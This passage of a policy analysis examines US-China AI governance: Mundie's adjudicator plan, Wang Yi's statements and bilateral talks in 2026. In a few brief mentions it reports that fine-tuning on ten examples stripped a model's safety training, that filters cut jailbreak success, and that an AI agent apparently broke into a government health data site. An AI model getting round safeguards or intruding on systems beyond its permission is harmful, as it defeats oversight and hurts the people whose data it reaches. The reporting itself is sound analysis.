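Government hackers are a bigger problem for the plan, because their own law authorises them. American law allows US intelligence agencies to break into foreign networks, and China can authorise its own agencies to do the same. If each adjudicator follows the law of the country where the AI system runs, it will approve a Chinese agency's scan of the power grid in Ohio from Beijing, or an American agency's scan of the grid in Shanghai. The plan would therefore not have stopped Volt Typhoon, the hacking group that Washington attributes to the Chinese state.

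Separate pages avoid a negotiation over free speech, which would certainly fail. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values", and the country's earlier AI regulation emphasised political controls, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. With separate pages, a Chinese-made assistant could discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square with a user in Chicago and refuse to do so in Chengdu. But if a student in Boston has an assistant write to her parents in Chengdu about the crackdown, American law protects the message and Chinese rules forbid it. Mundie gives no rule for deciding which applies. American companies would also have to enforce Chinese censorship through a layer that their own government had helped to design. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and lost most of its business there as a result. Congress would probably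 not let the US government sponsor the kind of censorship that Google gave up.

### The fables and the evidence on reliability

Mundie proposes to teach machines shared beliefs partly through fables. Friedman says he learned that lying was wrong from the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, and he thinks such stories put complex truths into a form that machines can absorb. Around March 2025, Mundie and some colleagues used 200 fables from two countries to train a large language model in basic moral reasoning. Mundie told Friedman that the experiment was small but "showed promise".

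Friedman doesn't name the countries or the model used in the experiment, or say how the team decided the results were promising. No publication about it has been found. A convincing test would have involved training one copy of the model on the fables and another on 200 ordinary stories, then giving both dilemmas that neither had seen.

Two hundred fables is also very few. In *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) used small AI models to generate three million fables, at about 13.5 cents per thousand for the best of the models. At that rate the whole collection would cost roughly $400. The supply of fables therefore doesn't limit the idea, but it is still unknown whether they change how a model behaves.

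There is some reason to think that the stories in training data affect how a model behaves. Most training data includes many stories in which AI goes insane or betrays humanity. Geodesic, a research group, tested whether a model can be kept from absorbing that picture of AI, and reported mildly positive first results in *Special Persona Training Hyperstition Progress Report 2*. But what a model learns in one setting may not carry over to another. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes a model that was trained on invented documents and came to believe that some AI systems count as moral persons. The model argued for this in conversations about AI welfare, but in more loosely related conflicts between humans and AI systems, it mostly behaved like the version without this training.

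It is easier to test whether a model understands a fable than whether it acts on one. The benchmark *MORABLES* (2025) tests whether models can match fables with their morals. Only the largest models did well, and even they gave inconsistent answers when the researchers altered the questions, which suggested that they were partly relying on memory. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* concludes that today's best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. The moral part of the check is therefore less far-fetched than when Friedman wrote, although an adjudicator also has to cope with people trying to fool it.

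The legal part has better evidence behind it. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors wrote 40 typical student questions about contracts, answered them, and then judged the answers without knowing which came from AI. They preferred the AI's answers 75% of the time, according to the Reuters report in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). There is still a similar gap, because a student's question comes with its facts supplied, unlike the request in Ohio.

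Another worry is how often a layer that checks every action would make mistakes. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*, the researcher Ho says "we know surprisingly little" about how often legal AI goes wrong, and counts over 1,700 legal cases involving facts, cases or laws that AI had made up. Like Mundie, Kolt and Caputo (2026) want AI systems to follow the law, but their *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists as open questions which laws a given system should follow and how to test its compliance in real settings.

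Wrappers do work, within limits. In January 2025 Anthropic described a pair of filters that check what goes into its model and what comes out, mainly for help with chemical weapons. In its automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but most of the forbidden answers on that subject are easy to define, and the same failure rate across everything the law covers would let through many crimes.

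### The zone of trusted AI

The plan uses trade to bring in other countries. Washington and Beijing would declare a zone of trusted AI, and any country that wanted to trade with them or connect to their AI systems would have to make its systems comply. A Korean carmaker that sells in both markets would have to install the adjudicator, regardless of the South Korean government's view.

Few exporters could afford to lose both markets, so the zone would put real pressure on companies and governments. Terrorists have no exports to lose, so the zone could hinder them only indirectly, if it made AI without an adjudicator hard to find.

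The two governments would also have to offer the same terms, and China was already recruiting countries on its own. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A day later China published an initiative on mutual trust between AI agents, which Forkast interpreted as an attempt to set the technical terms for communication between them across borders.

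Even with common terms, somebody has to check that the adjudicator is present and switched on. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is under restraint too. Mundie's signatures would help in commerce, because a New York bank could reject any unsigned payment order from a Chinese AI agent without inspecting the agent. But a signature proves only that somebody with the right key approved the order, and a government that controlled the key could approve whatever it liked. A hacker also doesn't need the victim to accept a signature, since the power company's computers respond to a scan whether or not an adjudicator approved it. To be sure about each other's hackers, the two countries would need inspectors inside each other's data centres, including the secret ones, and Friedman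 doesn't propose any inspectors.

Open-weight models are the most serious difficulty. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the wrapper. The designers could train the rules into the model instead, as Mundie's team tried to do with the fables, but users can train them out again. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That model ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could have noticed the change, but nobody monitors what users do to a downloaded copy. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both published the weights of powerful models. Unless both countries also stopped their companies from publishing the most capable models, the adjudicator would hardly restrain the men in Friedman's cave, though it would govern law-abiding users fairly well.

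Friedman concedes that the plan "may be impossible" because the machines may already be able to elude ethical controls and Americans may be too divided to build shared trust with anyone. He answers that the goal is a basic set of enforceable limits, not perfection, and that doing nothing would be worse. He also invites better ideas. Mundie told the podcast host Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, that nobody currently has a solution to the trust question. He thinks reconciling the rules of many societies is the kind of complex problem that AI handles better than people do. AI may be better at finding the conflicts between two legal codes, but deciding which code should prevail is a political matter that more computing power doesn't settle.

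By January 2026, the idea had become part of a new Stanford initiative on trust in AI, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026). Pentland (2026), in *Trusted AI*, wrote that he had joined academics from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT who were working out the details of a US-China agreement on trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance. He expects faster progress there than on aligning AI with different cultures, because traders and bankers have had centuries to agree on how things should work. Some version of Mundie's design seems most likely to succeed in this area, because an adjudicator for payments would have settled rules to apply and counterparties who could insist on a signature.

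### The narrower proposal of May 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability, Mundie turned to more immediate measures. In Friedman's April column, *Anthropic’s Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026), Mundie wanted governments and companies to release such models only to the most responsible users, and to use the time gained to give defenders tools for repairing their software. He also wanted the United States to work with China and others to create protected spaces inside important networks, to which trusted companies and governments could move their critical services.

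In his May column, Friedman called on the two governments, the "G2", to join with the "I7", his name for the seven American and Chinese AI companies on his list. In The New York Times, Mundie said the two countries must take the lead in controlling the distribution of agentic systems and in building defences, for themselves and everyone else if the systems leaked. Friedman proposed no working groups this time and didn't say what each company would have to promise.

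This version avoids several of the objections to the adjudicator. It requires no shared ethics, no ruling on speech, and nothing installed in toasters or cars. Seven companies are also easier to watch than every device on earth. If one of them publicly released a dangerous model, the other government would know within hours, though a secret handover to an intelligence agency would be much harder to detect. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* also argues for moving early, because a rule on AI could still hold while the relevant actors are few, whereas American tariffs and export controls came after China's industries had become entrenched.

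The list of seven is already missing Elon Musk's xAI and China's Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Open weights therefore remain a problem for the narrow plan too, but a smaller one, because the governments would need to hold back only models with dangerous hacking skills. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models, and China's access to American ones, among the issues the two sides have yet to address.

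Joint defence has its own difficulty, because attackers can use a list of unrepaired flaws to break in. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. American officials would worry that Chinese hackers might use a shared flaw before anyone had repaired it. Chinese officials have reason to worry about the same thing, since US agencies keep some of the flaws they find for their own use.

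Mundie expects hackers to get such tools "one way or another", so holding the models back only has to delay them while defenders make repairs. That is far more attainable than putting a moral adjudicator in every machine. But this narrow plan leaves out most of what the adjudicator was for, including US and Chinese trust in each other's products and control over AI systems that act on their own. Mundie had told Thoman that dealing with the threats one at a time would not be adequate.

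## Wang Yi's answer and Beijing's position

Wang had already said most of what he told Thornton and Friedman. On 26 September, as Xi's visit to the United States ended, Wang briefed Chinese reporters on the results, and China National Radio carried the full text. He said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI well, so that it always stays under human control and benefits the people. He repeated that sentence almost character for character in Xiong'an.

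Wang therefore gave the two Americans a standard formula rather than a considered response to their warning, though he changed some of the words around it. Chinese ministers usually keep to wording that Xi has approved, so the repetition doesn't mean that Wang disagreed with his guests.

| Topic | Wang on 26 September | Wang on 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the two countries | Major AI countries | First-tier AI countries |
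| Their task | To develop and manage AI well | The same, but "jointly" |
| Human control | AI always under human control | The same |
| Dealings with each other | Use their own strengths, not guard against each other | Guard against risks, but also cooperate |
| Misuse | Jointly prevent it | Not mentioned |
| Rules for AI | Not mentioned | Jointly discuss rules that apply worldwide |

### Wang's changes to the formula

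By using the term "first-tier", Wang claimed equal rank for China and argued that the two countries therefore share a duty. In September, Trump had said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, for the Global Times.

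Wang also gave cooperation a broader meaning. The visitors had asked for closer cooperation on one issue, the misuse of AI, which would be something like joint policing. Wang answered, in Xinhua's English version, that the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation", for purposes that include common prosperity. He was proposing joint development in addition to preventing risks. He didn't say what this would involve, but his September briefing gives some idea. In it he complained that some Americans stretch the concept of national security, suppress Chinese companies and restrict Chinese investment.

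Wang accepted that AI is risky and that the two countries share responsibility for it. According to the readout, he didn't repeat the claim that misuse is the biggest risk to stability, or mention misuse at all. That is a little odd, because he could have partly agreed with his guests by repeating his own line from September. Perhaps he did repeat it, and Xinhua's writers left it out.

But he had good reasons to avoid the ranking. In the September briefing, Taiwan was the obstacle he wanted Washington to remove from the relationship, and he could hardly agree a month later that something else mattered more. The ranking could also hurt Chinese companies. If misuse is the main danger, the obvious remedy is to stop publishing models that are good at hacking. DeepSeek and Alibaba would have to change more than the leading American companies, which mostly keep their models private.

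Xinhua's editors seem to have cared most about rank and rules. Their shorter Chinese report on Wang's meetings that day kept "first-tier", the call for cooperation and the worldwide rules, but cut human control and the visitors' ranking. The missing ranking is one more sign that the foreign-language reports left it out through ordinary trimming. Caixin took its headline from Wang's sentence about developing and managing AI jointly. Chinese outlets reprinted the readout, but no Chinese commentary on the meeting has been found.

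### Whether the visitors' words echo the official ones

In September, Wang called misuse 滥用恶用, roughly "improper use and evil use". Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) gives Xinhua's translation as "misuse and abuse". In the readout, Thornton and Friedman speak of 恶意利用, "malicious use". A China Economic Net commentary published on 1 October used a third variant, 恶意滥用, "malicious abuse". In July, Xi had called for measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use", according to the official English text quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

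Chinese officials and journalists were using several similar phrases before the Americans arrived, and the readout's writers could easily have fitted the visitors' remarks to them. But if they had pasted in the official formula, they would probably have written 滥用恶用. The small difference is weak evidence that they were translating something the visitors had said, since Chinese writers also vary their wording. The ranking is harder to explain as borrowed from Chinese sources, because neither Wang's briefing nor the commentary calls misuse the biggest risk to anything.

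It is equally hard to show that Beijing took the idea from Friedman. He wrote of "malign uses" in May 2026, but China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and cross-border criminal gangs, a list close to Friedman's list of attackers. The idea may also have spread through unofficial talks, such as those between Tsinghua University and Brookings, which had reached 14 rounds by June 2026.

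The overlap shows that Beijing conceded nothing by printing the Americans' remark. A reader in the Chinese foreign ministry would have read it as two foreigners endorsing half of an existing Chinese position.

It is less certain that Trump had endorsed jointly preventing misuse. Wang said in September that both presidents had agreed to do so. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the American think tank SCSP (2026) says the White House announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and attributes the call to prevent misuse to Xi alone. The Indian news agency PTI also reported the agreement, in The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), but relied on Wang and Chinese official media.

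### The case for worldwide rules

Wang's insistence on rules for everyone addresses a weakness in Friedman's May plan for two governments and seven companies. Banks and hospitals in Kenya or Brazil run on much the same software as American ones, but their governments would have no say in decisions that affect them. Hackers can work from any of these countries, and the governments there would have little reason to arrest them for a group that excluded them.

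The general principle comes from the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed on 1 September 2025 in Tianjin, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a mainly Eurasian security group. Xi based it on five ideas: the sovereign equality of states, international law, multilateralism, putting people first, and practical results. They include no guidance on what a government should do about a model that can break into a power company. Klaus Schwab praised the initiative in his interview with CCTV News during the forum but said it now needed detailed plans.

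Beijing's most concrete plan for AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, when he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Beijing also backs two United Nations initiatives on AI.

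Li's warning appeals to governments that worry more about lacking AI than about its misuse. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on closing the gap in access to AI, with US support. An agreement limited to keeping powerful models from dangerous users might also keep them from poor countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests joint pilot projects instead, on subjects such as disaster management, smart agriculture and epidemic warnings. He also wants more sharing of open-source technology, which is hard to reconcile with keeping hacking tools away from criminals. His essay is part of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

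China's domestic record partly supports its claim to take the risks seriously. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the registration of algorithms, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. SCSP, which is otherwise sceptical, notes that the agency's latest governance framework covers loss of control and the use of AI in biological attacks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. China founded its own AI safety institute in June 2025. The institute's leaders include Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

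Chinese companies have been slower. According to Thorbecke, the research group Concordia AI found that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year, although the country's monthly output of papers on advanced AI safety had risen by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but doesn't publish the results. By 1 December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

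### The fear of containment

Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, who reported the warning, linked it to American export controls and blacklists, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. Chinese officials expect that "safety" could be used the same way. Xi made a similar point in a July speech, in which he called for human control of AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

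If the two governments agreed that no company could train a more powerful model until it had passed certain tests, whoever was ahead when the rule began would stay ahead, and the limits on chip sales would continue. If Americans had written the tests, a Chinese model might fail them for reasons that had little to do with danger, and Washington could then cite the failure when urging other countries not to buy the model.

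Some Americans have given Beijing grounds for suspicion. In July, former US officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They were probably trying to win over sceptics at home, but their argument appeared in the South China Morning Post, which people in Beijing also read.

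In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. Lim (2026) noted in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that an essay by Amodei also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Amodei had publicly argued for tighter chip controls on China in January 2025. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, gave a less rhetorical explanation in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), calling AI a "core sovereignty capability" and saying that China was not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies.

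Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná, describes how the suspicion reinforces itself. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. This can happen even if neither side wants a race. Paraná recommends regular official dialogue, including exchanges about cyber risks and misuse.

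The fear makes more sense for some kinds of safety talks than for others. A pause would freeze an American lead, and joint testing of models would reveal what Chinese companies can do. Warning the other government that a terrorist group was using an AI model to attack power stations would do neither.

Yuyuan Tantian seems to have reached much the same view after the summit. In *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实*, which CCTV News (央视新闻) published on 1 October 2026, the account wrote that the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous months. It named two "low-hanging fruits" on which experts from both countries already agreed: creating a channel for reporting AI incidents and preventing misuse of the most dangerous capabilities, for example by terrorists.

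But the article also warned that the two sides might mean different things by "risk". Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". According to the article, Americans worry about whether AI could destroy human society, while the Chinese side worries about specific harms from its actual use. The article called for the two governments to agree first on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't. It also criticized the Western AI safety community as a small elite that included few Chinese and seldom discussed the global South, and argued that standards written without China would not win wide acceptance.

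### What Chinese scholars say

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, comes closest to the visitors' view. Her essay from before the May summit, which opens the collection by Xiao and colleagues, emphasizes cyberattacks and biological misuse. She worries that small groups or even individuals could acquire capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. She also adds a step that Friedman's columns leave out, writing that in an atmosphere of deep mistrust, a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

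Xiao Qian's view differs slightly from the Xiong'an claim, because for her the incident needn't be malicious. She thinks governments will find it hard to tell a malfunction from an attack and may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. An American military AI system that malfunctioned near the Chinese coast could start the same crisis as a terrorist with a laptop. Yuyuan Tantian, which interviewed her in the autumn, reported that she thought working against misuse was in China's interest.

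Sun wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. The shared risks he lists include loss of control, deepfakes, and terrorists and other non-state actors. But he insists that this cooperation must not create a "G2", the name Friedman used for the two governments in his May column. Beijing can't easily justify a two-power arrangement to the developing countries it is courting.

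Xiao Junyong (2026), a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives malicious use a lower priority in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*. He begins with autonomous weapons and the danger that one could set off a nuclear escalation before any human could intervene. He mentions malicious use later, in a list of shared problems that includes hallucinations, data breaches and biased algorithms. On 2 November, *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), an opinion piece by Zhang Yue in Yicai Global, again urged cooperation on safety, crisis communication and technical standards.

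All these scholars favour cooperation, which is also government policy, so their agreement shows little about what they themselves think. Their differences over the main danger are more informative, since the government doesn't seem to require one answer.

央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an early October edition of CCTV's weekly world affairs programme, would have given viewers a different impression from the one Friedman's readers got. It concentrated on accidents in which American AI went wrong, rather than on criminals using it. The examples were a CNN report that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, and an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health data site.

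### Governance as a route to influence

American sceptics think Beijing talks about governance mainly to gain power over the rules. Thorbecke, who supports the safety talks, agrees that Beijing sees rule-writing as a source of geopolitical leverage. An organisation that China founded, and that the United States hasn't joined, could favour Chinese technical standards, and countries that adopted them would find Chinese systems easier to buy.

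SCSP raises a related doubt about whose control Xi means by "human control". Its main evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with the risk to political security from hostile forces that use fake audio, video and automated accounts to stir up the public. He warned that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could cause unrest. He wanted stronger party leadership and tighter control of online information.

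The misuse Friedman has in mind is people attacking hospitals and power grids. If Beijing's definition also covers a satirical video of Xi made in California, an American agreement to help prevent misuse would also be an agreement to help with censorship. Wang's September phrase doesn't exclude that broader definition.

The usual reply is that seeking influence is normal and doesn't make a proposal insincere. In July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems, so Washington is also trying to make other countries depend on its technology. The Chinese Communist Party is determined to control information, so it has its own reasons to fear a rogue AI system or a gang of hackers with a powerful model.

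Chinese officials have made the same points for years. MIRI, a Californian institute that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, quotes China's UN ambassador telling the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button". MIRI collected only statements that support its own hopes, and a government can easily make such statements without acting on them. The regulations that Chinese companies must obey are better evidence, although most restrict content rather than hacking ability.

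Suspicion of Beijing's motives is therefore a good reason for Washington to be careful about joining a Chinese-led organisation or accepting its standards. It is a weaker reason to refuse to work together against terrorists and criminals, provided the two governments define the offence narrowly enough to exclude political speech. Wang tied cooperation to worldwide rules when he spoke in Xiong'an, but Yuyuan Tantian's willingness to start with the easiest problems suggests that Beijing might accept the narrower work first.

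## Washington's position and the official talks on AI

The White House, the State Department and the US embassy in Beijing do not appear to have responded to the Xiong'an meeting, and the only coverage found is Chinese. An official may have answered a reporter's question about it, but governments seldom react to what private citizens tell a foreign minister.

The best guide to the American position is therefore what the Trump administration has said and done elsewhere. Its officials accept that AI creates risks for both countries, and in 2026 they resumed talking to Beijing about them. They are also determined to stay ahead of China, and they see the Chinese state as a likely misuser of AI. That makes the visitors' request harder to grant, because the visitors wanted Beijing as a partner against misuse.

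### What the two governments have agreed since 2024

The official meetings have produced no signed agreement on AI. Each government has published its own account of them, and the accounts only partly overlap.

| Meeting | In both accounts | In one side's account only | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Constructive talks | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: objections to US restrictions | No second round for two years |
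| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important | No known means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | More talks on AI | China: a formal dialogue between governments | Exchanges in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue, an incident channel, and another exchange in or by November | China: agreement to prevent misuse jointly | No published rules for the channel, and no report of a November round |
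| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing specific | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans in military decisions. China: AI always under human control | No explanation from either side |

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks at their November 2023 meeting, and officials from the two countries met on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the talks ended without decisions or a joint statement, as most people had expected. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But the White House added that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Misuse was therefore on the official agenda more than two years before Xiong'an, as a US accusation against China.

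Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander write in a Brookings commentary that the Geneva meeting stalled. They recommend that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement, which is still the most specific commitment on AI that both governments have put in writing. The United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement required little of either side, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles, and neither offered the other any way to check.

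The talks then stopped. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper article from the week of the May summit, someone who had briefed the incoming Trump team recalls urging it to continue the dialogue. The team didn't seem interested, and its view was "far more laissez-faire".

### The return to talks in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, changed the administration's mind. White House officials said such systems made a communication channel with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. China had suggested a formal dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. Expectations were low, partly because neither man's ministry specialises in AI.

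After the May summit in Beijing, China announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an AI dialogue. The United States had issued no similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. However, aisafetychina noted that Bessent described coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements. The United States had thus acknowledged that talks would happen, but had publicly committed to less than China had.

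Trump also told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. CSIS called Trump's comments unprecedented. These comments suggest that conversations between the two governments about malicious use tend to begin with each listing what the other has done.

Reuters reported in July that the first AI talks under Trump would take place before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent was to lead the American side. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political discussions and was still deciding which ministries should send people.

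Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told ThePrint that the Chinese had their own concern about safety, which was whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough. A few days before the summit, the two sides discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

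The summit produced nearly identical American and Chinese announcements of a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement was in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, the name that Trump prefers for AI and that federal agencies now have to use. The Chinese one was the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together. The only notable difference is that the next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

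Neither passage mentions misuse. Wang told reporters the same day that the two countries had jointly promised to prevent it, but his own ministry left that out. The most likely explanation is that Xi raised the subject and Trump didn't object. If so, Thornton and Friedman were asking in October for a promise that China said it already had but the United States had never confirmed.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI agent running in an American data centre broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing within hours that the break-in was an accident or a crime, not an attack by the US government. The value of such a message depends on details that neither government has published. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)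 reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. No report has surfaced of a separate round by the end of November.

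### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' meeting. Thorbecke reported in her 1 December column that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. She wrote that China, in its account, said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Wang had used the same phrase in September and again in Xiong'an.

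Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government is known to have released a written statement of the agreement.

The three accounts are compatible, but they describe commitments that differ widely in scope. Even Bessent's version changed as he spoke, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to the idea that no major military operation should start without a human. Both navies have guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. If the software in such a gun counts as AI, Bessent's first wording would require a person to approve each shot, but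 his last would not.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who launches a drone swarm and lets it select targets for the next ten hours is involved in the attack but doesn't control which targets it hits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

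The Lima agreement covered one decision, and both governments put it in writing. The reported Shenzhen understanding may cover thousands of decisions, but the public account of it comes from one participant speaking on television. If a Chinese or American commander later let an AI system act on its own, the other government would have no published text to cite. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, and leaders sometimes reach an understanding that their officials turn into a text months later. So far, his account is an American claim that fits China's public position but hasn't been specifically confirmed by China.

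The military understanding also has little to do with the warning from Xiong'an. It concerns weapons that act without a human, whereas Thornton and Friedman were talking about people who use AI to do harm. For example, a pilot who bombed a power station with an AI system's help would comply with every version of Bessent's rule.

### The case for leading and talking at once

Bessent sees no conflict between competing with China and talking to it. In his speech he said he wanted the two countries to show they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". On CNBC he said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

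This argument is better than it may first appear, as the Mythos episode illustrates. Anthropic could give selected companies a head start on repairing their software only because nobody else had yet released a model as good at hacking. If a Chinese company that publishes its models had built such a model first, attackers and defenders would have received it on the same day. An American lead can therefore provide some of the time that Craig Mundie, Friedman's adviser, hopes to gain from an agreement with Beijing, and it doesn't require Beijing's consent.

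The talks would then deal with dangers that a lead in AI can't remove, such as one government mistaking an accident for an attack. There is a good precedent for holding talks while competing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while both were still rapidly building missiles.

But a lead provides extra time only if the leading company chooses to hold its model back and nobody steals it. That time can't exceed the gap between the two countries, which is only months for the best models. The policy also assumes that China will keep talking while being told to stay in second place, a position Beijing rejects in its warnings about containment.

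Washington's pursuit of a lead in AI also limits what the talks can achieve. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Washington can easily accept alerts and shared testing methods because they don't slow anybody down. Friedman proposed in May that both governments control who gets the most dangerous AI agents, which would make American companies lose customers. An administration that puts the lead first would probably accept such a limit only if it believed that Chinese companies were observing it too.

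### The November chip rule

Four days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips. American rules already required a licence to ship such chips to Chinese companies. But a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and train its models over the internet.

The new rule is meant to close that route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement doesn't cover the recommendation systems of online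 shops and social media.

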